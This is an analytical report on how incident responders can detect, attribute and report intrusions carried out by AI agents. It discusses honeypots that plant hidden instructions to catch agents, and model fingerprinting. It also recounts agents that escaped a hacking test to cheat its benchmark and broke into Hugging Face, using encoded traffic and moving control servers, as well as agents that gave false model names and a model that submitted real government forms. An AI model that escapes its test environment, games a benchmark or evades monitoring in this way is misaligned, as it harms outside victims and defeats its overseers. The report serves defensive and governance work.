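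An ordinary bot cannot follow the hidden instruction, but a curious person can, so the researchers also timed the replies. In their tests, agents built on the model GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most of the ordinary bots that attacked the servers also replied in under 1.7 seconds. The researchers therefore needed the hidden instruction to distinguish agents from bots and the reply time to distinguish agents from people.

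In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person who had followed the instructions in the text. A later copy of the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows 16,629,593 interactions, with 14 "potential" agents that passed the instruction test and 3 "confirmed" ones that also passed the timing test.

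These numbers cannot give an error rate because nobody knows who was behind the 14 sessions, so "confirmed" overstates what passing two tests shows. The tests would also have missed any agents that ignored the hidden text, leaving them uncounted among the millions of ordinary attempts.

Other decoys have produced more detailed examples, but they are no more conclusive. daily.dev's *Catching AI red teamers in the wild* summarises a case in which a decoy website received 58 requests in 19 minutes from one address on the anonymity network Tor. The visitor switched between three kinds of software, took fake passwords from the page's hidden comments, worked in bursts and changed strategy partway through. The passwords are the most interesting detail because using them required understanding the page. But this was one session, and a person with a few tools could have done the same.

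Hidden instructions have become less useful for identifying which model an agent runs on. In November 2026, Pasquini and colleagues tested a standard version on five newer models in 30 simulated attacks. No agent gave its real model name, and in every run that the researchers could assess, the agent recognised the text as an attempt to manipulate it. More than half of those agents also called the server a trap. Even so, agents sent something to the address in the hidden text 27 times. A defender who only wants to know whether a language model is present could still learn that from the response, but would reveal the decoy in the process.

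### Fingerprinting studies and the missing error rate

Fingerprinting means identifying software from the characteristic traces it leaves. *FP-Agent* (2026) compares how people and AI browsing agents type on web pages. People left an average of 120 milliseconds between keystrokes, while the four agents with a measurable gap averaged between 0.6 and 9.5 milliseconds. A classifier using behaviour separated the groups almost perfectly in the test data. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model behind a browsing agent from its actions and timing. Their F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and wrong answers, was as high as 96 percent across 14 models.

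These agents were shopping or looking things up. An intruder working through a command line usually sends whole commands, so there may be no keystrokes to time. In their main experiment, which is closer to a real attack, Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that gave out fake credentials only after the visitor stated which model it was and wrote some text, such as a record of a planned change. They then sent agents built on 15 models to attack these services in seven kinds of task, from finding weaknesses to stealing data.

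On the two services that collected both the name and the text, the method identified the right model in 90 to 92 percent of runs, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing. Most of the accuracy came from the stated name, which alone was right in 84 to 90 percent of runs across the three services that asked for it. Writing style alone identified the right model in only 36 to 54 percent. Ordinary servers don't collect a stated name or a writing sample, so an organisation working from normal logs should expect accuracy closer to that of writing style alone, or worse.

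An earlier result is more encouraging about using ordinary logs. Pasquini and colleagues report that a system called Trace used an agent's commands to identify its model family correctly in 98 percent of sessions. But Trace chose among only seven models, one per family, and was trained and tested on a single scenario.

All the attackers in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment were AI agents, so the study tested whether a defender can tell which of 15 models is attacking, not whether a defender can tell an AI from a person. Their style classifier always picks the known model whose writing is closest, so it would also label a human who filled in the form as one of the 15.

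*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports a false-positive result for a tool that looks for unauthorised agents on a company's own computers. The tool raised no alarm in nine harmless episodes, three of them involving programs built to behave exactly like agents. This is a very small sample, since a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 28 percent would still pass nine such tests about one time in twenty. According to the paper, one of the nine was no longer a fair test because it involved a setting that had caused false alarms. The tool can also inspect programs and settings on the machine where the agent runs, which an organisation under attack from outside cannot do.

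None of these experiments measured how often human or scripted intruders show the signs on Hugging Face's list. The university trial offers a way to find out, because it gave professionals and agents the same job on the same network. If the organisers kept suitable logs, analysts could count repeated successes, malformed commands and parallel sessions in both groups without knowing which participants were human. Penetration testers are not criminals, and ten is a small sample, but even a rough count would be better than what responders have now.

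### How much a sign should change the estimate

The missing error rate matters because responders need it to work out how much a sign should change the odds that an intruder is an AI agent. The odds after seeing the sign (the posterior odds) equal the odds before anyone looked at the signs (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how often the sign appears in agent intrusions divided by how often it appears in all others.

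Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of the intrusions an organisation investigates involve an agent, and that a sign appears in 80 percent of those and in 4 percent of the rest. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 4, or 20, so the posterior odds are 20 to 99. An intrusion that shows the sign therefore has about a 17 percent probability of involving an agent.

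In a hypothetical set of 10,000 intrusions, 100 involve an AI agent, and 80 of those show a given sign. The sign also appears in 396 of the other 9,900, so only 80 of the 476 intrusions that show it involve an agent. Seeing the sign therefore raises the probability of an agent from 1 percent to about 17 percent, but an agent is still the less likely explanation.

Reducing the sign's false positives would help much more than improving its sensitivity. If the sign appeared in every agent intrusion instead of 80 percent of them, the probability that an intrusion showing it came from an agent would rise only to 20 percent. If it appeared in 1 percent of other intrusions instead of 4 percent, that probability would rise to 45 percent. Most of the fingerprinting studies measured sensitivity, that is, accuracy on known agents.

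A second sign can raise the probability substantially. Suppose it appears in 60 percent of agent intrusions and 6 percent of others, a likelihood ratio of 10. If the two signs are independent, the odds become 200 to 99, or about 67 percent. But signs often share a cause. A badly written attack script might both repeat successful steps and send malformed commands. If 30 percent of non-agent intrusions with the first sign also show the second, and the figure for agents stays at 60 percent, the second sign only doubles the odds, and the probability reaches 29 percent.

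| Assumed prior | After one sign | After two independent signs | After two signs that share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 17% | 4% |
| 1% | 17% | 67% | 29% |
| 10% | 69% | 96% | 82% |

Responders should look for signs that have different causes. Repeated commands and pointless commands may both come from an AI agent losing context, or from one bad script. Repeated commands are better evidence of an AI agent when paired with a correct answer to a question hidden in a decoy, because a bad script that repeats commands is very unlikely to answer the question correctly.

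The prior is the hardest number to choose. Palisade's early results, in *Hunting for AI hackers*, put AI agents at about one in a million attacks. With that prior, the sign in the example would raise the probability that the attacker is an AI agent to only about one in 50,000. But Palisade's figure described routine attempts on exposed servers when hacking agents were new. It would be far too low for a serious intrusion in late 2026, because CISA has since responded to numerous attacks by agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues wrote in May that policymakers lacked an empirical basis for assessing the threat. For now, a responder has to choose a prior by judgement, and should try several to see whether the conclusion changes.

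Base rates also explain why these signs work better in an investigation than as an alarm on all traffic. *Tracing the Chain* (2026), a paper on intruders who relay their connections through hacked machines, gives the example of a million pairs of connections an hour, ten of them malicious. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent would raise about 10,000 false alarms an hour to find those ten. Once other evidence has confirmed an intrusion, there are far fewer cases to examine and the base rate among them is much higher.

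A 17 percent chance that the attacker is an AI agent may still be enough to act on. Responders lose little by saving the contents of a server's memory or checking whether stolen credentials have turned up elsewhere, even if the suspicion is wrong. They would need a much higher probability before telling the public that an AI attacked the company.

### What the AI developer can see

When an attacker uses an AI model through its developer's service, the developer has account records and the agent transcript, so it does not need behavioural signs to know that an AI was involved. It does have to work out whether the activity is a real attack or an authorised security test, which can look much the same in a prompt. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot access many of the most diagnostic traces, such as records of a model's activity.

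A developer can also see attacks on more than one victim. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers used the company's Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations. Each organisation could see at most the intrusion into its own systems, while Anthropic could compare all of them and see the messages in which a person gave the agent new directions. A victim that sees the agent pause for an hour cannot tell from the pause whether it was waiting for its operator or its server had crashed.

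The developer's view also has gaps. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers already spread steps across several models and companies, so no single company may see enough to recognise an attack. One developer might see only a request to fix some code, while another sees only a request to summarise a list of servers. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer sees what they ask it to do.

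Investigators occasionally find direct evidence of the AI. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server. In another case, cited by Pasquini and colleagues, the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model DeepSeek and the harness Hermes Agent from files that an attacker had left exposed. Malicious software can also contact a model from inside the victim's network. In June 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team documented a program called LAMEHUG that got its commands from a language model as it ran. The victim's network logs could then show connections to an AI provider. Such connections are normal on a network where staff also use AI tools, and Elastic recommends using them as background for an investigation, not as proof of an attack.

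### Why "an AI agent" does not name a culprit

Once responders establish that an AI agent broke in, they still have to determine which model and harness it used, who ran it, and whether that person or company wanted the intrusion. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions is often little help with the others.

What an intruding agent says about which model it is can't be relied on. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, agents gave at least one false model name in 32 percent of runs, although nobody had told them to lie. On one of the services, 13 of the 15 models at some point called themselves Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old Anthropic model, though none of them was. Finding "claude" in an organisation's logs therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's model attacked it. Writing style was less accurate overall but harder to disguise. When agents concealed their names in a separate test, style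 still identified 77 percent of them, compared with 81 percent normally.

The harness may be easier to identify, because it has fixed behaviors, such as how long it waits before stopping a slow command. Pasquini and colleagues correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92 percent of runs on a decoy designed for the purpose. But popular harnesses have many users, and anyone can download several of them, so knowing that an intruder used Hermes Agent, for example, does little to narrow the search for the attacker.

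Identifying the model correctly does not identify who ran it, but the affected organisation can then ask the model's developer, which may be able to find the customer if it has account records. At 90 percent accuracy, one inquiry in ten would go to the wrong company. An organisation with a shortlist of two or three likely models would do better to ask each developer in neutral terms than to accuse the first.

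Network addresses can mislead too. *Proof Over Prediction*, by the security company Zenity, reports that attackers hijack exposed AI systems and use them to run hacking agents against other targets without the owner's knowledge. The traffic then leads to a company that is itself a victim.

The benchmark names in Hugging Face's logs could have misled investigators in a similar way. They correctly pointed to ExploitGym, but Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by Schneier, shows that the benchmark's maintainers had no part in running the test. The names showed what the agents were looking for and suggested that somebody was testing a model, but they did not identify OpenAI. A criminal practising on the same benchmark might have left the same names.

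Human intruders often leave hints of who they are by reusing tools and methods from one attack to the next. Cardiet (2026), of the security company Vectra AI, argues in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* that these hints were mostly absent from the July intrusion. It had no persona and no team with a known style, and its control servers kept moving. Cardiet suggests that an unintended intrusion may have no threat actor to find. Defenders can still track the techniques, such as the reuse of stolen credentials, whether a person or an AI agent is using them.

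Intent is the hardest thing to establish from logs. The same model and harness would leave much the same traces whether a criminal had chosen the target or the agent had reached it on its own while doing something else. A ransom demand would suggest malicious use, but the absence of one proves little, because spies do not send ransom demands.

### Wording the conclusion

Because these claims rest on different evidence, a report should give each its own level of confidence. Hugging Face did this quite well in its disclosure of 16 July. It stated as fact that an agent was responsible, described the framework as "appearing to be built on an agentic security-research harness", and said that the model was not known. However, it also guessed what kind of model it was, which was unnecessary and turned out to be wrong.

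In their harness test, Pasquini and colleagues separate strong evidence, or "strict" readings, which only the harness could have caused, from weaker "leans", which the model might have produced by itself. Strict readings were available in 44 percent of runs and were correct every time they settled the question. Leans correctly settled another 47 percent but were sometimes wrong. Responders could similarly ask whether a person or a script could have produced each sign they find. A person or a script could have produced most of the signs on Hugging Face's list.

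A simple scale for the claim that an agent was involved could look like this:

| Wording | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| AI involvement unknown | No useful signs, or too few logs to look for them |
| AI agent possible | One or two signs that a script or a person could easily explain |
| AI agent suspected | Several signs with different causes, after responders have checked the ordinary explanations |
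| AI agent confirmed | Agent logs or a developer's transcript that match the organisation's own records |

Palisade's "confirmed" agents would only be "suspected" on this scale, because the project's only evidence was its visitors' behaviour. The top level requires a match because an agent's logs can contain false statements and someone could leave behind logs from a different attack.

Calling an attack "autonomous" requires separate evidence, because a victim's logs rarely show whether someone was giving instructions from elsewhere. Most affected organisations could defend the statement "We suspect that an AI agent carried out many of the commands; we do not know how far a person directed it."

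The report should also include the signs and alternative explanations the team considered, and the date of the assessment. If the team calculated a probability, it should publish the assumed prior and error rates next to the result, because a bare "67 percent" looks like a measurement. If the team found no evidence of AI involvement, the report should also specify which logs the team examined and for what period, because a quiet agent under an experienced operator might show none of the signs.

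## Incident categories and what a report should contain

In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted that. The department processed none of the applications and reported no compromise of its systems. An analyst counting cybersecurity incidents might therefore record none, while one counting uninstructed actions by agents might record one, or 20.

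A taxonomy, or shared set of categories, settles such questions in advance. Organisations use it to count and compare incidents, route each one to the right team or authority, and decide whether a legal duty applies. A category that suits one purpose may not suit another. Researchers looking for trends want a broad category that includes near misses, but a company that must report within days wants a narrow one with clear limits.

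Anyone publishing a count of AI-driven incidents should also state whether it is per campaign or per affected organisation, because a single runaway test could otherwise look like several separate attacks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and entered accounts on four other services, which could be counted as one incident for OpenAI and five for the services involved.

### Schemes for intrusions and schemes for AI harm

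Security analysts often describe intrusions with ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Its tactics are an intruder's immediate goals, such as getting in or stealing credentials, and under each tactic are the techniques for achieving it. Analysts can use the catalogue to compare intrusions, check which techniques their tools would catch, and link techniques to a known hacking group, but it has no standard place to record whether a person or an AI model chose the techniques.

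VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, is better suited to counting. The telecoms company Verizon developed it and uses it for an annual report on data breaches. An analyst records who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and how. The actor is external, internal or a business partner, and has a motive such as money or espionage. In the July intrusion, OpenAI was the external party, but its agents had the motive, which was to cheat on a test. An analyst who enters only one actor and one motive has to treat the company and its agents as one.

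Schemes for AI incidents start from the AI system and the harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes an AI incident, in which harm has occurred, from an AI hazard, in which harm could plausibly occur. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 data elements, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC are turning into an international standard. Garris reports in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that the draft standard had 36 elements as of May 2026, and that the largest group of them described the harm. The finished standard is planned for October 2027 and will not specify who must report, to whom or when.

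The OECD's vocabulary is likely to spread, since the European Commission (2025) also aims to follow it where possible in its draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems. But some break-ins are hard to classify under a scheme based on harm. If an agent reads a confidential file and does nothing with it, a security analyst can record a breach of confidentiality, but an analyst using an AI-harm scheme has to decide whether anyone was harmed. The ISO draft avoids part of this problem by including events that "can result in harm".

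The AI Incident Database collects mostly press reports of very different events. One recent entry concerns a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a partner. This breadth is useful for studying AI in society but of little use to a security team. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University finds that AI incident records in general contain too little about the systems involved and rely too much on second-hand accounts, according to a talk summary in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*.

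MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data. Garris groups ATLAS with the cybersecurity frameworks. A new draft taxonomy from NIST (2026), open for comments until 18 December 2026, also covers attacks on AI agents. Both schemes mainly address AI as the target, whereas an agent that breaks into an ordinary file server is the attacker.

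An affected organisation can therefore fill in most of an ATT&CK or VERIS record from its own logs, but it may have to leave the AI sections of an OECD-style record blank. A developer with agent transcripts but no access to the victim's systems can fill in most of those AI sections, but may have to leave much of the ATT&CK or VERIS record blank.

### The European Commission's template

The European Commission has published a serious-incident report form for developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU AI Act's category for the most capable models. The form dates from 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, and follows Commitment 9 of the EU's voluntary code of practice. Which incidents developers must report, and how quickly, are separate legal questions.

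The nine fields below come from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The right-hand column illustrates them with facts that OpenAI and Hugging Face had published by the end of August 2026. It does not reproduce any report that OpenAI filed.

| Field | What it could contain for the July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates | 9 to 13 July |
| Harm and affected group | Code run on 41 Hugging Face production servers; four private repositories downloaded; five customer datasets accessed |
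| Chain of events | A hacking test, an escape to the internet, a base on an outside server, then Hugging Face |
| Model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype |
| Evidence of the model's involvement | OpenAI's records, and credentials that both companies recognised |
| Developer's response | Agents shut down, test blocked, outbound access cut |
| Recommendation to the authorities | For example, to warn other sites that host benchmark answers |
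| Root cause, including outputs, inputs and failed safeguards | The test's instructions, the agents' attempts to find its answers, and the flaws that let them out |
| Related patterns, such as near misses | OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July |

Dating an incident also requires choosing which event marks its start. Hugging Face's summary in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, reposted by skybrian, covers actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. OpenAI could reasonably start earlier, when its agents reached the internet or when they took over one of its internal services. The Commission accepts approximate dates, but an analyst measuring how long such attacks last would need to know which event each report treats as the start.

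Developers put the first seven items in the initial report and can add the root cause and related patterns later. If they lack a required fact, they record that it is missing. Allowing more time for the root cause is sensible because a developer forced to name one in the first few days would probably get it wrong. However, act legal points out that the form has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A regulator comparing two reports on the same incident could mistake a correction for a contradiction.

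The last field may be the most valuable for unintended intrusions. OpenAI's two earlier alerts looked manageable separately, and anyone required to list them together would have had a better chance of noticing the pattern. The form is weaker on the intrusion itself. Developers can describe the techniques under "chain of events", but their wording may differ too much for the reports to be compared. The form also has no separate fields for how autonomously the model acted, what people did during the attack, or how confident the developer is.

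### What NIST has proposed

At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed calling attacks on AI "AI cybersecurity incidents" and harms done by or with AI "AI-induced incidents". An agent's attack on an ordinary company would be an AI-induced incident, even though the company has suffered a cybersecurity incident. Malicious use would be classed as misuse. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably be classed as a malfunction, because the slides list "reward hacking" (getting a good score without doing the intended task) under that heading, along with hallucinations and flattery.

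This is more than a labelling problem because NIST plans its work along the same lines. One of its two proposed workstreams would update cybersecurity response practices for attacks on AI. The other would recommend responses to misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety. A hospital attacked by an agent needs cybersecurity advice about an AI attacker, which neither workstream clearly covers. Nelson comes closer to covering this case by sorting incidents according to the AI's role, as a victim, a deceiver or a "force-multiplier" for attacker or defender. One incident can involve several of these roles, so an analyst would not have to choose between them.

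More than 400 people took part in the workshop. NIST's 2 November bulletin announcing the resulting report lists "unintended actions" alongside misuse and malfunction. Including this category is an improvement because an agent that breaks into a server to complete its task may be working exactly as its training shaped it to.

The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA go further. They define a control incident by its source, the AI system, rather than its target, so it need not affect anyone outside the company. By that definition, OpenAI already had a control incident on 5 July, when it found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The agencies also define a near miss, in which no control incident happened but one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

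The definition of a control incident excludes malicious use, which has no equally precise term of its own. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to set its own severity scores and leave common ones to future work, so for now one developer could rate an incident "moderate" that another would rate "severe".

### Grading autonomy

A useful grade of autonomy would distinguish the July intrusion from the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, though many people would call both highly autonomous. In July the agents chose the target themselves, whereas in the espionage campaign people chose the targets and stepped in at important moments.

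The OECD's incident monitor lets users filter cases by level of autonomy, from systems that only advise a person, through systems whose actions a person must approve or can veto, to systems that act with no human involved. Where the July agents fall on this scale depends on whether the analyst grades the control people had or the control they used. Nobody at OpenAI approved the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests the top level. But staff were monitoring the tests and could have stopped them, as they considered doing on 27 June, which suggests the level below.

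Another approach is to estimate the AI's share of the work, as in Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent, but the result depends on what is counted. Suppose a person had directed the July intrusion with 20 messages while agents carried out its 17,600 recorded actions. The AI's share of the actions would be 99.9 percent. But if the person had used those messages to choose the target, the way in and the data to steal, most of the important decisions would have been the person's.

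Researchers have also proposed the category of a "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", or HACCA. Such an agent could run a whole operation without supervision for weeks or longer, matching what ten experienced hackers could do with several months and up to a million dollars. It would need offensive hacking skills and five operational capabilities. The table assesses the July intrusion against those five capabilities, on both a generous and a strict reading.

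| Capability | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up and maintaining infrastructure | Yes: the agents built a base on an outside server | No: the models themselves still ran on OpenAI's machines |
| Coordinating many copies | Yes: about 700 agents joined the attack | Yes |
| Acquiring computing power and money | Yes: they used other people's servers | No: they earned or stole no money and could not have paid their own way |
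| Evading detection and shutdown | Yes: they encoded traffic and moved their control servers | Unclear: neither habit proves an intention to hide |
| Adapting and improving | Yes: they replaced failed methods with new ones | No: they did not make themselves more capable |

From the same facts, the generous analyst scores the intrusion five out of five and the strict one scores it one. The comparison is hypothetical, and real analysts with a good manual would probably agree more often. But some of the disagreement is inherent, because the HACCA criteria describe what a system can do, while an incident report records what it did on one occasion. For example, an agent caught after ten minutes may have had no chance to show that it could raise money.

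The RAND Corporation's resource scale, which underlies the HACCA threshold, has a similar weakness when applied to incidents. It runs from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a state with 1,000 people and a billion dollars. The July intrusion would rank near the bottom because it lasted four and a half days, but the production systems the agents took over justify a higher rank.

Even with a fixed scale, it is hard to grade harm consistently. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic, and a language model applies it to the AI Incident Database. The project reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. A reader cannot tell whether that is good without knowing how often the two experts agree. Anyone proposing an autonomy scale should have several analysts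 grade the same cases independently and publish how often they agree.

Analysts would probably agree more if they recorded who made a few key decisions instead of giving one overall grade. Five decisions would cover most intrusions: the goal, the target, the way in, whether to go further, and when to stop. For each, the analyst enters "a person decided", "a person approved", "the agent decided" or "unknown". In the July intrusion, OpenAI set the goal and the agents made the next three decisions. Nobody on the attacking side decided to stop, because Hugging Face cut the agents off. In the espionage campaign, the entry for the target would be "a person decided". Victims would often have to enter "unknown", which is more informative than a guessed grade.

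### One intrusion in two schemes

The next table maps the July intrusion to ATT&CK techniques. The facts come mainly from Elastic, noze and Willison, and another analyst could reasonably choose different techniques.

| ATT&CK tactic | What the agents did | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Resource development | Took over an application with a weak access key on the cloud service Modal | Compromise Infrastructure |
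| Initial access | Used a malicious dataset to read secrets from a Hugging Face server, then run code on it | Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| Credential access | Collected passwords and keys for cloud accounts and clusters | Unsecured Credentials |
| Lateral movement | Moved between clusters with a shared administrator credential | Use Alternate Authentication Material |
| Command and control | Sent instructions and results through public web services | Web Service |
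| Collection | Copied private code | Data from Information Repositories |

A defender could use this table in many ways, such as to check whether their own data-processing servers expose secrets. But every row would be the same if a human gang had carried out the same attack. The coding also omits the failed attempts, which Fortune reports made up most of the agents' actions.

Two security firms coded the case themselves. One of them, Deepwatch, used ATT&CK together with ATLAS and entered "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" as the intrusion set, a field that normally names a hacking group or a related series of attacks. This at least records that an agent was responsible. However, analysts track groups because they return with similar habits, and OpenAI has since shut down the model mainly responsible. Another company testing a different model could cause a very similar intrusion with no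 connection to this "group".

Secure Blink used only ATT&CK and labelled its mapping a hypothesis because neither company had published one. Outside analysts should adopt that label as standard practice. Their interpretations of the activity can also differ. Deepwatch describes the harmless commands among the agents' activity as noise meant to evade detection, while the Cloud Security Alliance attributes much of the repetition to agents losing track of what they had done. An analyst who accepts Deepwatch's explanation might include an evasion technique that another would leave out.

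The OECD's method produces a very different record of the same case. The monitor's public entries include the following fields, shown with reasonable values for the July case in brackets: the AI principle at stake (digital security), the industry (IT hosting), the affected stakeholders (businesses), the type of harm (economic or property), the severity ("AI incident") and the AI system's task ("goal-driven organisation"). Someone researching harm across industries could use this record, but a security team could not, because it omits how the agents got in, which credentials they took and whether the weakness still exists.

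The record also does not distinguish attacks by AI from attacks on AI. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks*, an entry with an AI-generated description and explanation, covers both prompt injections against companies' own agents and attacks carried out by agents. Its labels are almost the same as those suggested here for July. Its "severity" is "AI incident", which separates actual harm from potential harm but does not show how bad the harm was.

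### Fields to add to an ordinary report

Attaching a short AI section to the existing cybersecurity report would be better than merging the two kinds of scheme, which would produce a form too long to fill in during an emergency. Garris sees the ISO standard's description of the AI and the harm as a similar complement to other frameworks. Six fields would record most of the information that an ATT&CK coding of the July intrusion leaves out. The last two columns of the table show how the answers changed between Hugging Face's first disclosure and OpenAI's technical report.

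| Extra field | Hugging Face, 16 July | Both companies, 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of autonomy, by decision | Agents chose many steps; who chose the target unknown | Agents chose the target, the way in and how far to go |
| Confidence that an AI was involved, and the basis | High: behaviour in the logs and some of the agents' own logs | Confirmed: OpenAI's records match Hugging Face's |
| Intended or unintended | Unknown | Unintended by OpenAI |
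| Model and safeguards | Unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, with reduced safeguards |
| Human intervention | Unknown | Staff set the test and let it continue after alerts; nobody directed the attack |
| Transcripts preserved | Some agent logs recovered; developer unknown | OpenAI holds records, which outside investigators have examined |

Five of the six answers were wholly or partly "unknown" at first, so the form has to make "unknown" an easy and acceptable answer. If the software rejects blank fields, a tired responder will pick the most likely option, and someone will later count that guess as a finding. Each answer also needs a date and the name of whoever supplied it. "Unintended" is more credible from an investigator who has read the transcripts than from the company that could be sued. In July, even knowing that the agents were trying to cheat on a test was not enough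 to establish what OpenAI had intended.

The human intervention field should cover people who could have stopped the agent as well as people who directed it. If it covered only direction, the entry for July would be "none", and the record would omit OpenAI's decisions to let the tests continue and then to resume them.

Responders who have to fill in the transcripts field early in the investigation are more likely to ask the developer to save the records before routine deletion removes them. In an abstract published by NIST, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity warns that forensic work on agents fails unless someone has captured, before the incident, what is needed to reproduce their behaviour. Rather than just answer "yes", responders should therefore list what survives, including the exact model version, its instructions, its tools and permissions, and its outputs.

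Some of these details could help other attackers, particularly a description of which safeguards were missing. The full answers can go to an authority and only general ones to the public, provided that both versions carry the same incident number. The affected organisation and the developer should use that number too. In July the two companies investigated the same intrusion separately for days, and a regulator receiving their reports that week would have had no obvious reason to file them together.

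## Reporting deadlines for organisations that are attacked

An organisation that has found an intruder may have only hours or days to tell an authority, so its first report will usually contain many unknowns. A reporting clock consists of a legal deadline and the event that starts it. The starting event can matter as much as the number of hours. For example, a 72-hour clock that starts when staff first notice something odd can run out before a 24-hour clock that starts when they have worked out how serious it is.

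### The parts of a reporting clock

Each deadline applies only to certain organisations, which laws usually define by sector, size or the data they hold. If the same intrusion affects a hospital and its small software supplier, the hospital might be the only one required to report it.

The event that starts the deadline varies more. Under India's general rule, it is when an organisation notices an incident or hears about it from someone else. Under the planned US rule for critical infrastructure, it is when the organisation has a "reasonable belief" that a reportable incident has occurred. In a passage quoted by JD Supra, CISA accepts that organisations may need "some limited time to conduct preliminary analysis" before forming that belief. The US Defense Department's rule for contractors has a lower threshold, since it also covers activity that "may have" occurred. Under the EU's rule for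 banks, the shortest deadline starts when the bank classifies the incident as major.

It is harder to define when an organisation has "noticed" an attack if software does the first round of monitoring. In July, Hugging Face's automated analysis flagged the intrusion during a weekend but did not page anyone. A strict regulator might count the deadline from such an alert, while a lenient one might count it from when a person reads the alert. With a six-hour deadline, this difference could determine whether a report is late.

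Most rules also require updates. The table sets out the main rules for reporting to authorities. Listed companies may also have to inform investors, and AI developers have separate duties.

| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | First deadline | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, US (not yet in force on 10 November 2026) | Many organisations in 16 critical sectors | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours | Promptly, when substantial new information appears |
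| CIRCIA, ransom payments (same status) | The same organisations | Paying a ransom | 24 hours | As above |
| NIS2, EU | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours, for an early warning | Fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware; final report a month after that notification |
| DORA, EU | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first; final report within a month of the latest intermediate one |
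| GDPR, EU | Organisations that decide how personal data is used | Becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | In stages, if facts are missing |
| CERT-In directions, India | Companies, service providers, data centres and government bodies | Noticing an incident or being told of one | 6 hours | When the authority asks |

The EU and Indian rows show the rules as adopted. The GDPR was adopted in 2016; NIS2, DORA and the Indian directions in 2022; and DORA's detailed time limits in 2025. NIS2 is a directive, so an organisation has to follow its own country's version. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches.

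### The US rule that is still waiting

The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, but the reporting duty takes effect only once CISA issues a final rule. CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. A target of May 2026 also slipped, and the government then aimed for September (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October. It was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and other organisations may do so voluntarily.

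The 2024 proposal covers organisations in the 16 sectors if they are too big to count as small businesses, plus some categories of any size, such as hospitals. CISA estimated that it would cover up to 316,244 organisations and produce 210,525 reports over 11 years, or about 52 a day. CISA put the cost over the same period at $1.4 billion to industry and $1.2 billion to the government. The total number of reports includes updates and repeat reports, so the share of covered organisations that report would be smaller than the two-thirds given by Cybersecurity Dive.

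*Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that the text of the final rule is not public and lists its scope, timelines and contents among the issues to watch. But under the U.S. Code, CISA may not require an incident report earlier than 72 hours after the organisation reasonably believes the incident has occurred. Congress would have to change the law for CISA to set a 24-hour deadline for attacks by AI agents.

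CISA then has up to 24 hours to pass a report to other federal agencies. If the organisation and CISA both use all their time, those agencies receive the report four days after the organisation reached its reasonable belief. That is nearly as long as the whole July campaign against Hugging Face, which lasted about four and a half days.

### Whether suspecting an AI agent changes the duty

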